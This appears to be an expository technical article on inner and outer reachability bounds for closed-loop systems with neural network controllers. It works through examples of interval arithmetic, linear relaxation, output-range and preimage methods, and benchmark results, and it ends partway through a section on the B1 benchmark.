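# Inner and outer reachability for systems with neural network controllers

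## Reachable sets and bounds on them from inside and outside

Reachability analysis calculates every state that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to show that a machine will avoid dangerous conditions, or that it will enter them. Researchers have studied it for decades in machines with conventional controllers. Since the late 2010s they have extended it to machines in which a neural network picks the control action, such as the thrust of a drone or the acceleration of a car. The network makes the calculation much harder.

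### The closed loop and its reachable set

The plant is the physical system being controlled. A differential equation x′ = f(x, u) describes its motion, where x lists the state variables (positions, speeds, angles) and u the control inputs. The controller usually runs on a digital computer, so it acts at intervals. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) gives the usual definition. At times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, the controller reads the state x(kτ), and the network N computes the input u = N(x(kτ)), which stays fixed until the next reading. The definition allows some processing of the network's inputs and outputs, and it treats the network's computation as instantaneous. The closed loop is the plant and controller together, with the plant's state determining the controller's input to the plant, and that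 input affecting the plant's next state.

Some researchers use discrete time instead. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) mostly considers a plant whose next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus bounded noise. The network is then the main source of nonlinearity in the loop.

No drone takes off from exactly the same spot twice, so the analysis begins with a set X₀ of initial states, often a small box. The reachable set at time t is

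R(t) = { x(t, x₀) : x₀ ∈ X₀ },

where x(t, x₀) is the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x₀. In discrete time the definition becomes a recursion: R(0) is X₀, and R(t+1) is the image of R(t) under one step of the closed loop. The union of the reachable sets over all times up to some horizon is the reachable tube. A safety property names a set of unsafe states and a horizon, and it holds if the tube and the unsafe set have no state in common. A designer may also require every trajectory to end in a goal set, which means that R(t) at the final time must lie wholly inside the goal.

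If R(t) could be computed exactly, such properties could be checked by comparing sets, but in general it cannot. Schilling and colleagues point out that whether a nonlinear closed loop reaches a particular state is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every such system. Reachability for the network alone is NP-complete, as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) notes. The reachable set can be computed exactly in restricted cases, such as a piecewise-linear plant in discrete time with a network of ReLU units (which output max(0, z) for an input z). In that case the set is a union of polytopes, but the number of polytopes may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

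Simulating a thousand flights gives a thousand states that the system reaches, up to rounding error. A crash in any of them is good evidence of a fault, but if none crashes, the system could still be unsafe because infinitely many initial states remain untried.

### Verified, refuted, undecided

An analyst who does not know the reachable set R can still compute two sets guaranteed to bound it. The outer bound O contains all of R and perhaps other states. The inner bound I contains only states that some trajectory reaches, though perhaps not all of them. So I ⊆ R ⊆ O.

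If the outer bound does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does R, and the property is verified. If the inner bound intersects the unsafe set, some real trajectory enters it, and the property is refuted. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, prove both rules and apply them to a car that a conventional, non-neural controller drives towards a reference position. The car starts within 0.1 of position zero, and the controller's two gains may take any value in narrow intervals. The outer bound never reaches position 1, so the car stays short of 1 for all gains in those intervals. The inner bound passes 0.95 in less than 4 seconds, so the car gets that far for some starting state and some gains.

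The property is undecided when the outer bound touches the unsafe set and the inner bound does not. The system may never reach any of the states in the overlap, because the outer bound can include unreachable states that the calculation could not rule out. The overlap alone therefore does not show that the controller is unsafe.

Inner and outer bounds can leave a safety property undecided, even for a function of one variable. In their lecture slides *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, Goubault and Putot bound the values of x² − x for x between 2 and 3. They use mean-value bounds, which need only the function's value at the centre of the interval and limits on its slope, and get the inner bound [2.25, 5.25] and the outer bound [1.25, 6.25]. The exact range is [2, 6], since the function increases throughout the interval. If values above 6.5 are unsafe, the outer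 bound excludes all of them, which verifies the property. If values above 5 are unsafe, the inner bound contains some of them, which refutes it. If the unsafe values begin at 6.1 or at 5.5, the outer bound overlaps them and the inner bound does not, so the bounds cannot decide either case, although the function is safe with the limit at 6.1 and unsafe with the limit at 5.5.

The gap is the difference between the outer and inner bounds, which in this example is 1 at each end of the interval. It is the sum of the outer slack, which is the distance from the true range to the outer bound, and the inner slack, which is the distance from the inner bound to the true range. The outer slack is 0.25 at the upper end and 0.75 at the lower end, and the inner slack makes up the rest. An analyst who doesn't know the true range can compute the gap but not how it divides into the two slacks.

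An undecided result for a closed loop has two possible explanations, and they call for different work. If the controller really does let the plant into the unsafe set, someone must retrain or replace it. If the bounds are merely loose, the controller can stay, and the analysis needs a tighter method or more computing time. Goubault and Putot described this as a problem of false alarms in a 2019 paper. Three years later, their paper *RINO* introduced a tool for systems with neural networks in the loop and proposed that the inner and outer bounds together make it possible to judge how conservative the analysis is. Whether the gap between the bounds can distinguish a faulty controller from loose bounds depends a good deal on where the looseness comes from.

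### Where an outer bound loosens

Most closed-loop methods repeat one cycle every control period, and *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) is a typical example. The algorithm passes the current set of states through the network to get a set of control inputs, combines the two sets, and propagates the result through the plant's equation until the next measurement. Each step can add states that the closed loop never reaches, and the next cycle starts from the enlarged set.

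The network's activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that its units apply, loosen the bound. A common method replaces each activation with two straight lines, one above it and one below, which hold over the range of inputs that the unit can receive. Take a ReLU unit whose input lies between −1 and 1. The lowest straight line that stays above the function runs from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.5 where the true output is 0. If the input lies between 1 and 3, the unit outputs it unchanged, and a single line is exact. The looseness therefore depends on how much of the curve the inputs cover. Everett and colleagues note that large initial sets make these linear bounds loose, and they partly tighten them by splitting the initial set into pieces and analysing each one separately.

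The plant's equation usually has no exact solution, so the analyst must enclose its flow. The standard way is a Taylor expansion in time, which consists of a polynomial in t plus a remainder that depends on the unknown solution during the step. The algorithm first finds a rough region that is guaranteed to contain the solution, then evaluates the remainder over all of it. An exercise in the lecture slides shows the size of the effect, with x′ = −x, x(0) = 1 and an expansion of order 3. The solution stays between 0 and 1, so x(1) equals 1 − 1 + 1/2 minus one sixth of some number between 0 and 1. This places x(1) between 0.333 and 0.5, while the true value is about 0.368. The uncertainty comes entirely from the remainder, since the initial state is a single point. Two steps of length one half narrow the interval to roughly 0.365 to 0.391. However, in their tests of RINO, Goubault and Putot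 found that smaller steps did not necessarily improve the result, because the remainder shrinks with the step but the algorithm also has to simplify its set more often.

The remaining slack comes from that simplification. A computer cannot store an arbitrary set, so the algorithm encloses each new set in a standard shape, in the simplest case a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the true set starts as an upright square 0.1 wide, and the system rotates it by 45 degrees at each step, which the algorithm computes without error. After one step, the smallest upright box around the square is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.141 wide. The corners of that box contain no true states, but the next step rotates the whole box and encloses it in a larger one. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began and still 0.1 wide, while the computed box is 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6 wide and covers 256 times the area.

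Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. It can make computed bounds grow enormously even when the system is stable. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a filter in which each new value is 1.8 times the last one, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small input. The values settle near 14, but when they are computed with interval arithmetic, their uncertainty grows from 0.1 to more than 117 at the tenth step and about 10³³ at the hundredth. In the real system the two terms partly cancel, because both depend on the same earlier values. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence and adds the widths of two uncertain quantities when it subtracts one from the other. The widths therefore obey the recurrence with +0.9 in place of −0.9, and in the long run they grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step, although the true differences between trajectories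 die away.

The box discards correlation, the information that a high value of one variable goes with a low value of another. In a neural closed loop, the correlation between state and control matters just as much. Suppose the next state is x + u, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and x lies between −1 and 1. The true next state is x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analysis that records only that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and lets any such u go with any x, gives the interval from −1.5 to 1.5. This is 50% wider than the initial interval, although the true interval is half as wide. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this, because only a pathological controller would apply both extremes of control at every state. Their own method keeps a linear relation between the measured state and the control input.

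Schilling and colleagues trace the same loss to combining separate tools. The best tools for differential equations and the best tools for networks represent sets differently, and each conversion between them drops some of the dependencies. The conversion happens in every control period, so the error builds up and soon makes the result useless. Schilling and colleagues convert more carefully and carry over the dependencies from the previous cycle. Goubault and Putot instead represent sets for both the network and the plant as zonotopes, a kind of centrally symmetric polytope. A linear map always turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so rotating the square adds no slack. Nonlinear functions still require an enclosure.

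Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is an alternative to propagating sets step by step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) attributes analyses too conservative to certify safety to approximate set propagation, and replaces it with a method that aims to compute optimal reachable sets. Goubault and Putot's 2019 paper describes Hamilton-Jacobi methods as more expressive but generally less tractable.

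### Single variables, joint ranges and the direction of time

Many bounds concern one state variable at a time. The projection of the reachable set onto a variable is the set of values that variable can take, whereas the joint range is the set of combinations that several variables can take together. Outer bounds on the projections give an outer bound on the joint range: if position lies in one interval and speed in another, the pair lies in the rectangle that the two intervals span. Inner bounds do not combine in this way. Suppose a system reaches exactly the states (s, s) with s between 0 and 1. Each variable takes every value from 0 to 1, so [0, 1] is an exact inner bound on each projection, but the square that the two intervals span contains the point (0, 1), which the system never reaches. As Goubault and Putot explain in their slides, the initial state that produces a given value of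 the first variable need not produce a given value of the second. An inner bound on a projection can therefore refute a property of one variable, such as a speed limit, but refuting a property of a combination, such as never being close to a wall while moving fast, requires an inner bound on the joint range. Such bounds are harder to get, and when the reachable set is thin, like the diagonal in this example, no rectangle with any area fits inside it.

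The analysis so far runs forwards in time, from initial states to later ones. Backward analysis starts from a target set and looks for the states that lead into it, which suits a designer who knows the goal or the hazard but has yet to choose the starting conditions. Everett and colleagues observe that for classical systems the two directions differ only by a change of variables. This does not hold for neural networks, because a ReLU unit sends every negative input to 0, so its output does not determine its input, and the weight matrices are in general not invertible either. Because no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) first computes a box guaranteed to contain every state from which the system can enter the target. It then searches that box for the largest part whose forward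 outer bound stays within the target, so an outer bound on the forward motion yields an inner bound on the backward set. When there are disturbances, states that may enter the target also differ from states that must, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) builds this distinction into its definitions.

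## One network alone: its output range and the inputs behind a given output

A closed-loop analysis has to bound the network's output once in every control period, so the network by itself is a natural first case. Its output range is the set of values it produces over a given set of inputs. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, treat this range as a building block for the reachable set of the whole loop. Because a network alone has no differential equation to enclose and no set to simplify from one period to the next, all the overestimation in an outer bound comes from how the analysis handles the network's units. Running the network on inputs from the set gives true output values.

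### A network with two units

Let A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 0.5) be the outputs of two units, and let the network return N(x) = A − B for x between 0 and 1. Up to x = 0.5, B is 0 and N(x) = x. Above 0.5, A and B grow at the same rate, so N(x) stays at 0.5 and the true range is [0, 0.5].

Interval arithmetic computes an interval for each unit in turn. A lies in [0, 1] and B in [0, 0.5], so the outer bound on A − B is [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1], three times as wide as the true range. The lower end would require A = 0 and B = 0.5 at the same input, but A is 0 only at x = 0, where B is also 0.

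Linear relaxation, which encloses each activation between two straight lines, keeps part of the dependence between the units. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, describe the form that bound-propagation tools use. A unit is stable if its input z cannot change sign, and then a single line is exact. If z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the unit is unstable, and the two lines give

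αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope α of the lower line may be any number from 0 to 1, since every such line stays below the function.

In the example A is stable and equals x. B is unstable, with z = x − 0.5 between −0.5 and 0.5, so α(x − 0.5) ≤ B ≤ 0.5x. Subtracting B from A gives

0.5x ≤ N(x) ≤ (1 − α)x + 0.5α.

The left side is never below 0. The right side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the outer bound is [0, 1], and with α = 1 it is [0, 0.5], which is exact. Every α in the allowed interval gives a valid bound, so a tool can search for the best one by gradient descent. If the search stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

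### What two runs of the network prove

The network outputs 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, and because it is continuous, it must also output every value in between. To see why, suppose a continuous function N takes the value p at input a and the value q at input b, with p < q, and let r lie between p and q. If the input set is a box, it contains the segment from a to b. Along this segment, g(s) = N(a + s(b − a)) is a continuous function of a single number s, with g(0) = p and g(1) = q. By the intermediate value theorem, g(s) = r for some s between 0 and 1, so the input a + s(b − a) produces r.

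The segment may leave an input set of another shape, but the result holds for any connected set. If no input produced r, every input would have either N < r or N > r. These two parts of the set do not overlap, neither is empty, and both are open in the set because N is continuous. By definition, a connected set cannot be divided this way, so some input produces r.

ReLU networks are continuous, so the outputs of two runs are the endpoints of a sound inner interval. Here that interval is [0, 0.5], the same as the outer bound with α = 1, so it is the exact output range.

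The argument requires a connected input set and a continuous network. If x may lie only in [0, 0.1] or [0.9, 1], the network outputs values from 0 to 0.1 and the value 0.5, but never 0.3. A controller that picks one action from a list is not continuous. For example, one that chooses between a push of −1 and a push of +1 never applies a push of 0. A strict proof must also allow for rounding error in the two runs.

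How much the inner interval adds depends on the property. If every output above 0.4 is unsafe, a single run at x = 0.5 refutes the property, and the interval adds nothing. If the unsafe outputs are those between 0.2 and 0.3, neither of the two runs produces one, but the interval still refutes the property because it shows that some input does.

The same reasoning applies to a closed loop if solutions exist up to a fixed time and the state at that time depends continuously on the initial state, as it does with a smooth plant equation and a ReLU controller. If two simulated flights end at heights of 3 and 5 metres, then some flight ends at 4 metres, up to the error of the numerical integration. For a single state variable, a few well-chosen simulations are therefore an alternative to an elaborate inner-bound method. The inner-bound method can still account rigorously for numerical errors, or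 cover disturbances that we would have to guess in a simulation.

The argument fails with two outputs. Suppose the example network returns the pair (A, B) instead of the difference. The pair is (0, 0) at x = 0 and (1, 0.5) at x = 1. In between, it moves along the horizontal axis to (0.5, 0) and then diagonally upwards, so it never reaches the midpoint, (0.5, 0.25). A continuous path in a plane can go around points between its ends, which a path along a line has to cross.

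Sampled outputs can surround a point that the network never produces, however many inputs are sampled. For example, a continuous function can map a square of inputs onto a ring, and a network that approximates this function closely enough also has no output at the centre of the ring.

### Range estimation to a chosen tolerance

In the example, the inputs that give the extreme outputs are obvious. For a larger network, we have to find them and prove that no other input gives a more extreme output. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) gave an algorithm for both tasks in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* and implemented it in a tool called Sherlock. Sherlock takes a ReLU network, a bounded polyhedron of inputs and a tolerance δ, and returns an interval that contains the whole output range and exceeds it by at most δ at each end.

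To find the upper end of the output range, the algorithm starts from an allowed input. It computes the gradient of the output there and the locally active region, which contains all inputs that switch on exactly the same units. This region is a polyhedron, and the network is linear inside it, so a linear program can find the input in the region with the largest output. The algorithm repeats the step from that input and stops when the gain becomes negligible. The result is an input with a known output v.

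The climb may have stopped at a local maximum below the global one, so a solver then searches all allowed inputs for one whose output is at least v + δ. If it finds one, the climb restarts from that input. Otherwise, v + δ is a proven upper bound.

The global search uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with input s and output z, Dutta and colleagues add a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

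z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ s + Mt, z ≤ M(1 − t).

M is a large constant. The constraints force z = s when t = 0 and z = 0 when t = 1, so they reproduce the ReLU function exactly. M has to be larger than any value that can occur in the network. If it were too small, the constraints would exclude valid inputs, and the solver's failure to find an input would no longer prove that none exists. Dutta and colleagues estimate M from the sizes of the weights and the box around the inputs.

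Minimizing the output of the two-unit network shows why both the local search and the solver are necessary. Suppose the algorithm starts at x = 0.8, with δ = 0.001. The output there is 0.5 and the slope is 0, so the local search stops at once. The solver then looks for an input with an output of 0.499 or less and finds one, say x = 0.3. In the region around 0.3, only A is active and the output equals x, so the linear program moves to x = 0, where the output is 0. The solver finds no input with an output of −0.001 or less, so the algorithm returns −0.001 as the lower bound.

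Each round of the upper search raises the estimate by at least δ, so the number of rounds is at most the distance from the first value to the true maximum, divided by δ and rounded up. When the algorithm stops, it has found an input whose output is v and proved that no output exceeds v + δ. These two values are an inner and an outer bound on the upper end of the range. By the argument above, the network also produces every value between the two extremes found. The user chooses δ in advance, and a smaller δ can take more computing time.

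The time this takes varies widely. Dutta and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each setting and allowed 20 minutes per network. With ten inputs and five layers of 50 units, Sherlock solved 99 networks when 5% of the weights were non-zero, 8 when 20% were, and none when half were. They also compared Sherlock with Reluplex, a solver that decides yes-or-no questions about networks. Of the 100 networks with five inputs, eight layers of ten units and half the weights non-zero, Sherlock solved 64 and Reluplex solved 12. Reluplex had to narrow down the range through repeated queries, a task its developers did not build it for, but it also had a looser tolerance of 0.01.

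Networks trained on real functions were easier to analyze than the random ones. Sherlock bounded the range of a trained network with six layers of 250 units in just under ten minutes. Another test used a controller with 500 hidden units for a plant with three state variables, x′ = z³ − y, y′ = z and z′ = u. Dutta and colleagues trained it to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead with a model of the plant. For states within 0.5 of the origin in every variable, the control input lies in [−2.68772, 3.00263]. The network's output therefore stays below an actuator's upper limit of 3.1 throughout this box, but exceeds a limit of 2.9 for some state in it.

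Dutta and colleagues also apply ranges to a classifier of handwritten digits. They let a block of 5 × 10 pixels in an image of a 5 vary freely. The score for the digit 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, and no other score exceeded 5.71, so the classification cannot change. Separate ranges can rule a label out in this way, but they cannot always show that a label is possible, because they may allow a combination of scores that no input produces. The paper's introduction is therefore wrong to claim that, in general, a label is possible if and only if the separate ranges allow its score to be the highest.

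### Linear bounds with splitting

A MILP solver searches over patterns of active and inactive units, and in the worst case the number of patterns doubles with each unstable unit. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers turned from exact solvers, which scaled poorly, to linear relaxation, which is fast but can leave a question undecided, and later combined relaxation with branch-and-bound to get definite answers.

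Branch-and-bound computes linear bounds for the whole problem and, if they are too loose, splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. A split can divide the range of an input or fix the sign of an unstable unit's input. In the two-unit network, one split on the sign of x − 0.5 gives the exact output range, even with the poor choice α = 0. Where x − 0.5 is negative, B is 0 and the output is x, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. Where it is positive, B is x − 0.5 and the output is exactly 0.5. Together the two parts give [0, 0.5]. On a larger network, the method saves work whenever the bounds on a part are tight enough that it needs no further splitting, so it rarely has to check every activation pattern.

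β-CROWN, a widely used method of this type, also feeds the split condition into the bounds. In the part where a unit's input z is at most 0, the term βz is never positive for β ≥ 0, so adding it to a valid lower bound leaves the bound valid. Once the tool has rewritten everything in terms of the network's inputs, the combined line may nonetheless have a higher minimum than the original one. The tool then optimises β together with the slopes α. The computation consists mostly of passes through the network, which suits graphics processors.

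α,β-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the winner of the verification competition, still uses bound propagation, combined with MILP solvers that tighten the bounds on individual units. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) also builds on β-CROWN and improves the choice of which unit to split. Björklund and colleagues estimate how much error each unit's relaxation adds to the final bound, and find that splitting on these estimates tightens the result faster than an older rule that cuts the samples into equal halves.

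Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal shrink the network before analysing it. They merge units in the same layer and give the merged connections intervals of weights, wide enough for the smaller network's range to contain the original one. They multiply the outgoing weights by the number of units merged, because an interval that only spans the old weights can miss outputs. For example, if an input of 1 passes through two units with all weights equal to 1, the output is 2, but a single merged unit with weight 1 would output only 1. In tests on a network for aircraft collision avoidance, keeping more units took longer and gave a tighter range, and different groupings with the same number of units gave noticeably different ranges. Merging can widen the range a great deal when the units' effects on the output cancel. In the example with units A and B, the outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so the merged weight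 is [−2, 2] and the output range grows to [−2, 2], wider than plain interval arithmetic gives.

### Why no fast method closes every gap

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to approximate a network's range when its inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. Each end of the estimated range must be within δ of the true end. With δ = 1/2 the problem is trivial, because 1/2 is always close enough to both ends. For any smaller δ, even 0.49, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It is also coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as proving that a logical formula is always true.

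The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Two ReLU units can form a ramp that rises from 0 to 1, and multiplying the input by a large number makes the ramp nearly a step. For inputs of 0 or 1, a step applied to X + Y − 1.5 acts as "and", and one applied to X + Y − 0.5 acts as "or". Wang and colleagues use these parts to encode a formula as a network whose maximum exceeds 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and is at most 1/2 − δ if none does. An estimate of the maximum within δ is therefore above 1/2 exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Deciding that is a standard NP-hard problem, so computing such an estimate is NP-hard too.

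Every fast method therefore leaves a gap larger than δ at one end or both on some networks, because if its inner and outer intervals were always within δ of each other at both ends, its outer interval would solve the hard problem. This is a worst-case result as the number of inputs grows, and the hard networks have one input for each logical variable. A controller with three or six state inputs need not be hard to bound, and a MILP solver that is slow in the worst case may still finish on it.

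The paper's other main result is that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance, there is a network for which simple interval arithmetic gives the function's range to within that tolerance on every box of inputs. Tightness therefore depends on how the network computes a function as well as on the function, so two controllers that behave identically can have outer bounds of very different quality. In the two-unit example, the network 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) computes exactly the same outputs as A − B on [0, 1]. Its ReLU unit ranges over [0, 0.5], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.5], with no slack. Constructing such a network in general takes a number of units exponential in the number of inputs, and the hardness result implies that no efficient general construction exists, under the usual assumptions about complexity.

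### Bounding the inputs behind a given output

The range shows which outputs are possible but not which inputs cause them. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into that set. For a controller with discrete actions, the preimage of "fire the main engine" is the set of states in which the controller fires it.

Suppose we want the inputs for which the two-unit network outputs at least 0.4. The true preimage is [0.4, 1], and the earlier linear bounds give inner and outer bounds on it. Since N(x) ≥ 0.5x, every input with 0.5x ≥ 0.4 qualifies, which gives the inner bound [0.8, 1]. Since N(x) ≤ (1 − α)x + 0.5α, an input can qualify only if the right side is at least 0.4. With α = 0 this condition is x ≥ 0.4, so the outer bound is exact. With α = 1 it is 0.5 ≥ 0.4, which always holds, so the outer bound is the whole interval [0, 1]. The choice α = 1 is therefore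 useless for bounding this preimage, although it gave the exact output range, and α = 0 gives the exact preimage despite its looser output range. A slope that minimises the worst-case output bound is not necessarily a good slope for locating inputs.

PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, approximates the preimage of an output set, meaning the inputs that the network maps into that set. It takes a box of inputs and a set of outputs described by linear inequalities, such as "the score for action 1 is at least the score for action 2". For each inequality, PREMAP computes a linear lower bound on the amount by which the network satisfies it. The inputs at which all these lower bounds are non-negative form a polytope inside the preimage. Linear upper bounds similarly give a polytope that contains the preimage. Zhang and colleagues choose α, the adjustable parameters of the bounds, to maximize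 the volume of the inner polytope or minimize that of the outer one. In robustness verification, α is instead chosen to give the best bound at the single worst input. Zhang and colleagues estimate volume by counting sample points, and because this estimate jumps as points enter or leave a polytope, they replace it with a smooth approximation that gradient methods can optimize.

One polytope usually fits the preimage poorly, so PREMAP picks the part of the input box with the largest estimated difference between polytope and preimage, divides it in two, and bounds each half again. For problems with few inputs, it halves the range of one input, trying each in turn and keeping the most promising. For images and other high-dimensional inputs, it splits on the sign of an unstable unit. In the two-unit network, halving the input range is enough. On [0, 0.5] the output equals x and the inner bound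 is [0.4, 0.5], and on [0.5, 1] every input qualifies, so the union is the true preimage. In general, the result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes that is valid whenever the user stops the algorithm.

PREMAP uses the coverage ratio, the volume of the computed bound divided by the volume of the true preimage, to determine when to stop. The ratio is at most 1 for an inner bound and at least 1 for an outer bound. In the two-unit example, the inner bound [0.8, 1] has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third. The user sets a target, such as 0.9 for an inner bound or 1.1 for an outer one, and PREMAP keeps splitting until it meets the target or reaches an iteration limit.

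Nobody can compute the true preimage exactly, but PREMAP estimates its volume by drawing random inputs, running the network on each, and counting those whose output falls in the target set. This works because one run shows whether a given input belongs to the preimage, whereas in forward reachability, checking whether the system reaches a given state requires a search over all the initial states. For preimages, an analyst can therefore estimate how much of the gap between the inner and outer approximations is inner slack and how much is outer slack.

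The linear bounds prove that the inner polytopes lie inside the preimage and that the outer ones contain it, but the ratio is a statistical estimate. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals to their successor tool, PREMAP2, and find that with 2,000 samples these are less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. The ratio also doesn't show where the missing or surplus volume lies, so an outer bound with a ratio of 1.05 may still extend into the part of the state space that matters.

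INVPROP, which Kotha and colleagues introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), tightens the outer bound by using the condition on the output to narrow the possible inputs of the units inside the network. Suppose the two-unit network must output at most 0.2. Since N(x) ≥ 0.5x, this requires x ≤ 0.4, while the true preimage is [0, 0.2]. But if x ≤ 0.4, the input to B is at most −0.1, so B is certainly inactive. The output is then exactly x, and the condition becomes x ≤ 0.2, which gives the exact bound without splitting. In its original form INVPROP computes only outer bounds. To get an inner bound, Zhang and colleagues apply it to the outputs that violate each condition and remove the resulting outer bounds from the input box, so only inputs certain to satisfy every condition remain.

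One step of a discrete-time closed loop is a function of the current state, so the same technique can find the states that lead into an obstacle. On a double integrator, a plant whose control input is its acceleration, INVPROP bounded the sets of states that reach an obstacle up to ten steps later. At the tenth step, its outer bound had 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The bound from ReBreach-LP, an earlier method, had 4,021 times the true volume and took more than twice as long to compute, even though ReBreach-LP split the inputs and INVPROP did not.

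### Cartpole

Zhang and colleagues test PREMAP on Cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The controller has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs a score for each of the two actions. For three ranges of the pole's angular velocity, they compute inner and outer bounds on the set of states in which the first action scores at least as high as the second. The target coverage ratios are 0.75 for the inner bound and 1.25 for the outer one.

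| Angular velocity | Inner: polytopes | Inner: ratio | Inner: time | Outer: polytopes | Outer: ratio | Outer: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 25 | 0.766 | 13.3 s | 1 | 1.213 | 2.1 s |
| −2 to −0.5 | 42 | 0.750 | 19.7 s | 8 | 1.242 | 5.8 s |
| −2 to 0 | 66 | 0.755 | 30.6 s | 22 | 1.246 | 11.5 s |

In the smallest region, the inner bound misses about 23% of the preimage's volume and the outer bound adds about 21%, but the inner bound needs 25 polytopes where the outer bound needs one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the edges of each sub-box help to trim an outer polytope, while an inner polytope has to satisfy stricter conditions than those edges impose. On Cartpole, the number of polytopes grows roughly in proportion to the target, but for a larger controller with several output conditions it rises steeply as the ratio approaches 1.

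Zhang and colleagues also ran a later version of INVPROP, which handles both kinds of bound, and report that PREMAP was more precise and faster on all the controllers. In their own Cartpole figures, however, INVPROP's outer bound was tighter, with a ratio of 1.119 against 1.242 for PREMAP, although it took 225 seconds and 196 polytopes where PREMAP took 5.8 seconds and 8. PREMAP stops as soon as it meets its target, so these figures don't show which method would be tighter given equal time. On a problem with only two inputs, in which a network assigns a vehicle to one of four parking spaces, INVPROP's outer bounds were slightly tighter and slightly faster to compute. Zhang and colleagues expect INVPROP to do worse on deep networks, because its computation grows quadratically with the number of layers, while PREMAP's grows linearly. Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 is at least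 ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks of this kind.

Exact preimages are out of reach for controllers of this size. An exact method took nearly an hour for each space in the parking problem, on a network with 20 hidden units, and could not handle the Cartpole controller at all. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, point out that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method gives up strict proof so that it can scale. It uses random decision trees to propose input regions, refines them by resampling, and guarantees with high confidence that nearly all of each region satisfies the output condition. Such a region is not strictly an inner bound, since it may contain a few inputs that violate the condition.

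Preimage bounds are still useful when verification fails. Zhang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a Cartpole region with angular velocities from −1.642 to 0, and after 6.9 seconds it found that the network does not choose the required action everywhere in the region. On the same region, PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes in which the network provably chooses that action, and they cover about 95% of the states where it does. An outer bound would also identify states where the network certainly chooses the other action, since this is true of every state outside the bound. The bounds don't determine the action for a state between them, but running the network on that state does.

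## Benchmark B1: an inner bound that refutes a safety property

In a closed loop, an inner bound has to hold after many exchanges between the network and the plant. In 2022, Goubault and Putot tested their tool RINO on systems including B1, which has only two state variables. RINO's inner bound proves that B1's controller breaks a simple safety limit.

### The system and its limit

The plant of B1 follows the equations

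x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁.

Benchmark B1 can be pictured as a mass on a spring, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and spring force −x₁. The controller adds the force ux₂², where u is the output of a network with three layers of 20 sigmoid units. Each unit applies the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The mass starts at a position between 0.8 and 0.9, with a velocity between 0.5 and 0.6. The controller sets u every 0.2 time units until time 7, or 35 times per run. The safety property is that x₁ never exceeds 1.

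This limit is hard to meet from the given starting states. With u = 0, the quantity x₁² + x₂² stays constant, so the mass would swing out to between 0.94 and 1.08, depending on where it starts. The controller can brake the mass, but the braking force is proportional to the square of the velocity, so it vanishes as the mass comes to rest. While the mass moves outwards, x₂² changes with x₁ at the rate 2ux₂² − 2x₁. Solving this equation from the fastest start, x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, shows that the mass exceeds the limit of 1 unless u falls below about −5.7 on the way.

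### Bounds from the slope

RINO computes its inner bounds using an extension of the mean-value theorem. *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, by Goubault and Putot, proves the version that the tool uses and builds on earlier work by A. Goldsztejn.

Take a continuously differentiable function f on a box, and let rᵢ be half the width of the box in the variable xᵢ. Suppose that the value of f at the centre lies between a and b, and that the size of the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, ignoring its sign, stays between lᵢ and Lᵢ throughout the box. Let l be the sum of the products lᵢrᵢ, and L the sum of the products Lᵢrᵢ. Then

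[b − l, a + l] ⊆ range of f ⊆ [a − L, b + L].

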